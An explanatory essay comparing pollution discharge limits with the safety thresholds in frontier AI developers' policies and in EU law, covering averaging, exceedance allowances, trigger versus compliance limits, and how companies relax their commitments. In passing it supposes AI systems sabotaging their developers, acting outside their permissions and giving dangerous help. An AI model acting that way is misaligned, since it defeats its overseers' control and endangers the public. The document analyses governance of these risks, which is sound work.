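# Safety limits for AI that must hold at all times and on every parameter

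## What a safety threshold is made of

A safety threshold is a level of some measured quantity at which the rules for a risky activity change. Regulators have long set such levels for wastewater, aircraft and nuclear power stations. The companies that build the most capable AI models began to write their own in about 2023. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set out the points past which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. Anyone who writes such a threshold has to decide, as the writers of pollution law did decades ago, whether it holds at every moment or only on average, and whether it holds for each measured quantity or only for a combined score.

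A threshold that an inspector can apply has seven parts: the parameter (the quantity being measured), its value, a measuring method, an averaging period, the conditions under which the threshold applies, the exceptions, and the consequence of crossing it. A limit of "no more than 7 milligrams of iron per litre" is incomplete because it could describe one sample or a month of samples, in dry weather or in a flood, and it doesn't specify what happens to a mine that reaches 8.

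### One line of a discharge rule

In the United States a factory or mine that pipes wastewater into a river needs a permit under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes national limits industry by industry, and permit writers copy them into the permit for each site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acid or Ferruginous Mine Drainage* contains these limits for acidic or iron-rich water from coal mines:

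| Parameter | Maximum for any one day | Average of daily values over 30 consecutive days |
|---|---|---|
| Iron, total | 7.0 mg/l | 3.5 mg/l |
| Manganese, total | 4.0 mg/l | 2.0 mg/l |
| Total suspended solids | 70 mg/l | 35 mg/l |
| pH (acidity) | 6.0 to 9.0 at all times | 6.0 to 9.0 at all times |

A mine must meet every limit, so very low manganese doesn't make up for iron that exceeds its limit. These limits are technology-based, meaning they reflect what good treatment equipment achieves. A harm-based limit would instead be based on the damage that iron does to a river.

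The table does not cover measurement, but its limits would be useless without it. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, a numeric limit is enforceable only if an approved test procedure for the parameter exists. Such procedures can be very exact. For settleable solids, a parameter that replaces suspended solids in wet weather, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coal Mining Point Source Category BPT, BAT, BCT Limitations* (1985) prescribes a one-litre sample in an Imhoff cone (a settling vessel), 45 minutes of rest, a gentle stir along the side, 15 minutes more, and then a reading. The test's detection limit is 0.4 millilitres per litre and the legal limit is 0.5, so halving the settling time might well change whether the same water passes. AI measurements are at least as sensitive to procedure. The rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests depends on which requests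 the testers send, how many times they try each one, and who judges the answers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that AI companies often rely on private in-house tests, which makes it hard for an outsider to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for discharge permits, the "maximum for any one day" for a concentration limits the average over the day, not the level at any moment. A mine with a steady flow could release water with 28 mg/l of iron for six hours and iron-free water for the other eighteen, and it would average exactly 7.0 mg/l, the daily limit. A mine that averaged 7.0 mg/l every day would pass all thirty daily tests but be at double the 30-day limit. Only pH has no averaging period.

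These limits apply only to water that, before treatment, has a pH below 6.0 or at least 10 mg/l of iron; mines with more alkaline water have no manganese limit. Rain also loosens the limits. For much acid mine drainage, a storm up to the two-year event (the heaviest 24-hour rainfall expected once in two years) removes the manganese limit and leaves a daily iron limit of 7.0 mg/l. A larger storm, up to the ten-year event, also removes the iron limit, and beyond the ten-year event only the pH range remains. The operator has to prove that the storm caused the discharge.

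"At all times" also has two exceptions, both in other parts of the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *pH Effluent limitations under continuous monitoring* (1982) allows a site that measures pH continuously to go outside the range for up to 7 hours and 26 minutes in a calendar month, or 1% of a 31-day month, with no single excursion longer than an hour. A permit writer may also relax the pH limit to slightly above 9.0 where a mine could not otherwise meet its manganese limit.

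An affirmative defence, unlike an exception, leaves the limit in force. The EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) describes one for an "upset", an exceptional incident beyond the operator's control that causes unintentional and temporary noncompliance with a technology-based limit. The operator must prove, with logs or other evidence, when the upset happened, what caused it, and that the plant was running properly. Careless operation and poor maintenance do not qualify.

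The last part of a threshold is the consequence of exceeding it. Under the permit conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations, any noncompliance with a permit violates the Clean Water Act, and the operator cannot argue in its defense that complying would have meant halting work. The maximum civil penalty was originally $25,000 per day for each violation, and is now $68,445 under the Code's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. A mine that exceeds its daily limits for both iron and manganese on the same day could face a penalty of up to $136,890.

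### Trigger thresholds and compliance limits

The iron limit is a compliance limit, meaning that the mine commits a violation by exceeding it. Most AI thresholds are trigger thresholds, and reaching one creates duties but breaks no rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defines thresholds as indications that further action is warranted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "if-then commitments" for commitments that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will take certain steps, such as tightening security around the model.

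Pollution law also has triggers. EPA's manual describes notification levels for industrial sites. If a discharge reaches one of these levels, the operator must promptly tell the regulator. These levels apply in addition to the compliance limits.

A trigger does not cap the quantity it refers to. A developer may build a model far past a capability threshold if the developer carries out the duties that follow, so the public's protection depends entirely on whether those duties are the right ones and whether the safeguards work. An inspector can establish a violation of the iron limit with one valid measurement, but with a trigger the inspector has to establish that the model crossed the threshold, what the developer then had to do, and whether the developer did it well enough.

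"At all times" also means different things for a capability trigger and a compliance limit. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen on Monday can generally still do so on Friday, so averaging a capability over a week makes little sense. Applying a capability trigger continuously mostly means testing often enough to notice when a model crosses it. The rate at which a deployed system complies with dangerous requests, like the iron level in a river, can change from day to day as users find new tricks and the developer changes its filters, so a limit on that rate could be met continuously or only some of the time.

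Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that existing frameworks and laws set out what developers should do as capability rises, and that a capability threshold alone does not stop an AI system from going wrong. They also want a ceiling, a safe operating limit along five dimensions (capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics) above which nobody should build or deploy a system. That ceiling would be a compliance limit, but it would also need the other parts of a threshold, and "society" and "ethics" are far from being parameters that a laboratory could measure.

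A regulator could combine the two types by using a capability as the trigger and, for any model past it, capping the rate at which the deployed system gives dangerous help.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI thresholds also differ in what they measure. A compute threshold measures the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total before training starts, but the total is a rough guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and include large harmless ones. Compute has also become a less reliable guide because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, developers now get more of a model's performance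 from reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) and from computation while the model is answering. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. AI developers use capability thresholds more than any other type.

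A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could, for example, prohibit the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage from rising by more than a given number of percentage points.

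To apply a risk threshold, somebody has to estimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues do this for each route to harm with a simple product:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The AI system's contribution is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, summed over all routes. In an invented example for one type of cyberattack, there are 200 attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. With AI there are 300 attempts and 8% succeed, for an expected $48 million, so the system adds $28 million a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers. If the factor for free download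 were 2, the added harm would be $56 million. A limit of $30 million would then permit public access through the servers but forbid free download, whereas a capability threshold would treat them alike because the model's capabilities are the same.

Risk thresholds are closest to what people care about, but they rest on numbers that nobody can yet estimate well. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a figure. Koessler and colleagues recommend, for now, using risk thresholds to work out where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage of standard risk management, before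 anyone has analysed the risk. Choosing the criteria first makes it harder to change them once the result is known.

### The strict rule and three ways to relax it

The strictest form of a compliance limit is short. Write x<sub>i</sub>(t) for the value of parameter i at time t, and c<sub>i</sub> for the limit on that parameter. Then:

for every time t and every parameter i, x<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ c<sub>i</sub>

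The formula means that every parameter is within its own limit at every moment. A range such as pH 6 to 9 counts as two limits, a floor of 6 and a ceiling of 9. Because the formula must hold "for every i", the rule is conjunctive, meaning that a good result on one parameter cannot make up for a bad result on another.

A rule-maker can loosen it in three ways:

- **Average over time.** The mean of x<sub>i</sub>(t) over a set period must be no more than c<sub>i</sub>. The 30-day iron limit has this form.
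- **Allow a set rate of exceedance.** The share of the time in which x<sub>i</sub>(t) is above c<sub>i</sub> must be no more than some small fraction. The monthly allowance for pH is of this type, with a cap on the length of each excursion as well.
- **Let parameters offset one another.** Divide each reading by its limit and require only that the average of these ratios be no more than 1.

The mining rules mostly don't allow the third. When a mine mixes two waste streams, the combined discharge has to meet the stricter limit for each pollutant. Toh and Jain don't allow it either in their scheme for deciding who may use which AI systems. They put a system in the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates.

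The table below gives invented results for an AI system on three parameters over five days, as failures per 1,000 test cases.

| Failure | Limit | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a dangerous request | 10 | 6 | 7 | **16** | 6 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Reveals personal data | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Acts outside its permissions | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | **6** | 2 | 2.8 |
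| Average ratio to the limit | 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.48 | |

The system fails the strict rule on days 3 and 4. It passes the averaging rule because all three five-day averages are well inside their limits. It also passes if each parameter may exceed its limit on one day in five. It passes the offsetting rule every day, but day 4 looks like the worst of the week under that rule, even though the overrun was 60% on day 3 and only 20% on day 4.

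A small change in wording can change the result. If the one-day-in-five allowance covers days on which any parameter is over its limit, the system fails, because there are two such days.

Neither averaging nor counting exceedances is always the more lenient relaxation. If the day 3 figure for dangerous requests had been 30, the five-day average would have been 10.8 and the system would have failed on averaging, but it would have passed on exceedances because only one day was over the limit. With daily figures of 11, 11, 11, 8 and 8, the system would pass on averaging, with an average of 9.8, but fail on exceedances because three of the five days are over. A count of exceedances depends only on how often breaches happen, while an average also reflects their size, so the count is a poor fit for any harm that grows with the size of the overrun.

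Even under the strict reading, this table is looser than the formula because each entry covers a whole day. If dangerous test requests arrive evenly through the day, a model could comply with all of them for 14 minutes, refuse the rest, and still pass with a score of 9.7 per 1,000.

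## Thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a company policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and change them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, the fifth version since February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was under revision in 2026, though in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

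### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic has thresholds for four risks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The table gives the most relevant thresholds in shortened form.

| Company and risk | What reaches the threshold | Number | What follows |
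|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential | None | Keep or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Only rough ones, in footnotes | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
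| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | None | Publish the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models that could replace all its research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Cost within a factor of 5; pace doubled | Security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
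| OpenAI, cyber, High | A model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A model that, without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | None | Safeguards during development as well |
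| Google DeepMind, cyber | A model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Review of a safety case before external launch |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Few of these thresholds have a value that anyone could compare with a test result. In its footnotes on novel weapons, Anthropic gives rough estimates, explaining that the rare experts number perhaps in the hundreds, that the well-funded team might have millions of dollars, and that the harm would be at least comparable to COVID-19. Elsewhere, the thresholds use adverbs such as "significantly" or "reasonably", whereas the mining rules give a number, 7.0 milligrams per litre.

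Similarly worded thresholds can also set different rules. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They propose a common minimum for all companies, derived from expected harm.

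### A threshold with a number

The clearest number in Anthropic's policy is the doubling of AI progress, and the company has had a lot of trouble with it.

Anthropic defines the doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If models normally gain a factor of 3 from extra computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms each year, ordinary progress is 9× a year, and the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81×. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. The doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate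 further.

Anthropic rewrote this definition twice within five months of introducing it. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to AI progress, not productivity. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

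In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the example above, that would be about 76× a year against a threshold of 81×. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the number did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

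On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy's wording, "observe or expect", also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

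It makes sense to count expectations because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic warned investors that it had failed in the past to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts.

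OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a numerical threshold, which is higher than Anthropic's. The level requires either an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold while remaining below OpenAI's.

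### Test dates, internal models and lapses

How soon a company discovers that a model has crossed a threshold depends on when it has to test. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required an evaluation every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company once finished an evaluation three days late because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then clarified how the interval was defined and extended it to six months. It argued that the three-month rule had pushed staff to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. That may well be right, but the company also relaxed a limit that it had failed to meet.

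From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a retest after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

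The deadline for internal models is less strict. If Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when the model is first used, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. The risk may be highest before publication, because Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first with AI systems that work inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained.

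OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires an assessment of a new frontier model before release, and of an existing model if the way people can use it changes significantly. It also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance. Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before external launches and, for its advanced AI research thresholds, before large-scale internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, nine of them specify how often to evaluate.

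Safety policies may set different rules for training and deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at the High level only before deployment, so the company may train the model before they are in place. Only the Critical level sets requirements during development. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but the current one has no such general rule for training.

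Testing only determines whether a developer must apply safeguards, which then have to work every day. Anthropic comes closest to addressing "at all times" directly. It recommends that developers across the industry have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to "continuously meet" this recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

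According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). It revised its past assessment of the chemical and biological risk upward but still rated the risk no higher than low. Anthropic has no limit on how long a safeguard may be down, unlike the mines, which have a monthly allowance for pH. Its policy requires it to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report, and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

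*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, identifies a related weakness in OpenAI's safeguards. It credits the company with covering misaligned behaviour during internal use, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Even if a safeguard ran without interruption, it could therefore be unclear whether it was strong enough.

### How a company can relax its duties

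All three companies can rewrite their own policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a log of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

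The largest change so far came in February 2026. In the original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The commitments to delay that remain depend on competitors:

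- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay as needed to do so.
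- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. At the end of November, it announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models may help to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Anthropic adopted this wait voluntarily and could end it.

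In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind warns that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. If each company may relax its requirements because another has, a single careless developer could lead the rest to relax theirs.

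### Risks without a threshold

The frameworks mostly treat each risk separately. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, harmlessness in biology doesn't remove the duty to add cyber safeguards. Anthropic likewise assesses each of its threats individually. (Meta's policy works differently, since a threshold there counts as reached only if all the enabling capabilities are present.)

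Although a strong result on one threat does not hide a weak result on another, large enough benefits could still outweigh the weak result. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need the approval of the board and the trust only if the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

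A policy leaves a larger gap when it sets no threshold at all for a risk. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyber test in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten. OpenAI had formal cyber thresholds, but Anthropic did not.

Ten attempts each are too few to prove that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. Two equally able models with eight completions between them would split them at least this unevenly by chance about one time in six. A test network is also an imperfect substitute for a real one. Anterola and colleagues use a similar exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, as the best public proxy for the ability that cyber thresholds describe, but not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

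Still, the two policies would have treated these results differently. Under OpenAI's policy, an outsider could argue about whether GPT-5.5 had automated whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, including whether the test network was hardened enough and whether two successes in ten amount to automation. The policy's wording contains no success rate, so the argument might not have been settled. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, even ten completions out of ten by Mythos Preview would have triggered nothing. Anthropic was free to restrict the model as tightly as it liked, so the comparison is not evidence that OpenAI was more careful.

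Anthropic deliberately left out a threshold for cyberattacks. In the 2025 version of its policy, it wrote that sophisticated automated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. In February 2026 it dropped the category without settling either, though it kept testing for cyber abilities. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy a Californian law, covers cyber offence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger TheZvi understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough for the main policy, but found it odd in August 2026 to leave them out of the core threats.

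That same month, after a few days of internal tests on a coming model named Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical cyber level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had reached the level, and applying a formal threshold this way partly makes up for its vagueness.

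### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed outside assessment of these policies. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapts from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

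Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting commitments that already exist in the industry.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median |
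|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The top score was lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unidentified risks. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies left themselves discretion over major steps, using phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause in development.

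These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions. They depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality, and they involve judgement. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. Because the total is a weighted average, strengths can make up for weaknesses, as under the offsetting rule for limits. A company could raise its score by appointing a risk officer while its thresholds remained as vague as before. Anthropic scored 75% on having such an officer, while the median company scored zero.

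### Why the companies avoid fixed numbers

Anthropic says its thresholds contain few numbers and change often partly because tests quickly become outdated. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped its fixed safety margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold, because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

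By August 2026, models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. A policy tied to those tests would have been little use by then. But without fixed tests, the company must rely more on its own judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its automated research threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like."

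Anthropic makes a similar argument about safeguards. It used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require, but came to find such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

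Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a reason to make a developer's duties conditional on what others do, but it doesn't affect whether a threshold should have a number. A company could publish an exact level of intolerable risk while admitting that it might not stop there unless others did too.

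Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is immature. But they argue that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards, and that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a weakening from a legitimate update. Anthropic's log does let readers see that the test interval went from three months to six, and why. Readers can compare the two intervals because both are numbers, which they couldn't do with two versions of "significantly".

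## Thresholds in AI law

The European Union and three US states have made parts of these safety policies compulsory. Their laws set exact figures for deadlines and fines, and use the amount of training computation to identify the most capable models. None sets a figure for how dangerous a model may be. Developers usually write that threshold themselves, and the laws require them to justify it, publish it or keep to it.

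### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems, meaning finished products and services, from the general-purpose models inside them. Its most detailed product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or act as safety components in machinery.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* contains the rule closest to a conventional limit. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article gives no values, so the provider has to choose them unless a technical standard supplies them. The provider of a hiring tool might decide that the tool may wrongly reject at most 4% of qualified applicants. This threshold limits how often the tool fails, so one wrongly rejected applicant is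 not a violation. The provider must set the threshold in advance, so it can't see a result of 6% and then declare 7% acceptable. The wording doesn't stop the provider from setting a new threshold of 7% and testing again, though it would still have to defend the remaining risk.

That remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A hiring tool's good privacy record therefore can't make up for discrimination, even if the tool is safe on average, and ten hazards that are each tolerable could still add up to too much risk. But the article doesn't define "acceptable", and it covers only risks that better design or information could reasonably reduce.

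*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use, which gives customers and inspectors a figure to compare with what they observe. But the article sets no period over which accuracy is to be averaged. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants in each of eleven months and 15% in the twelfth, with equal numbers applying each month. The yearly average is 4%, as declared. Few people would call that consistent, but the article doesn't settle whether it meets the requirement.

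After a high-risk system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements for such systems. This is the closest the Act comes to a limit that holds at all times. But the requirements themselves have gaps, so a provider can monitor a 4% threshold every hour and still not know whether one bad hour, or one bad month, counts as a breach.

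None of these rules applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities. The amended *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, so providers may have only three months to work with it.

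The Digital Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system that isn't intended for such material, the ban applies only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a user obtained a single image with an unforeseeable trick, the provider would not violate the ban but would have to respond once it learned of the trick. Even for material this harmful, the legislators required reasonable prevention rather than a limit of zero, and they did not specify a tolerable failure rate.

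### The largest general-purpose models

Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations fall under a different part of the Act, which already applies. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. The article does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable.

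The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter as independent experts. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

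Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to what the model can do and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore include tiers for cyberattacks in the framework it gives to the regulator, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none.

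The company then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it must include a safety margin. Suppose a company places a cyber tier at 50% success on a set of simulated attacks, and its model scores 45%. The company would treat the model as having reached the tier if its margin were ten percentage points, but not if it were three. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the test missed some of its abilities, or that safeguards are circumvented or switched off. As a signatory, Anthropic must justify some margin to the regulator, even though its own policy no longer specifies one.

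Measure 4.2 of the Code is stricter than the company policies. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again. This amounts to a compliance limit, and it covers development, for which Anthropic's policy no longer has a general rule. The Code also has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But the company sets the limit and judges whether it has met it. It may also express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the risk behind a tier may not be measurable even if the tier is.

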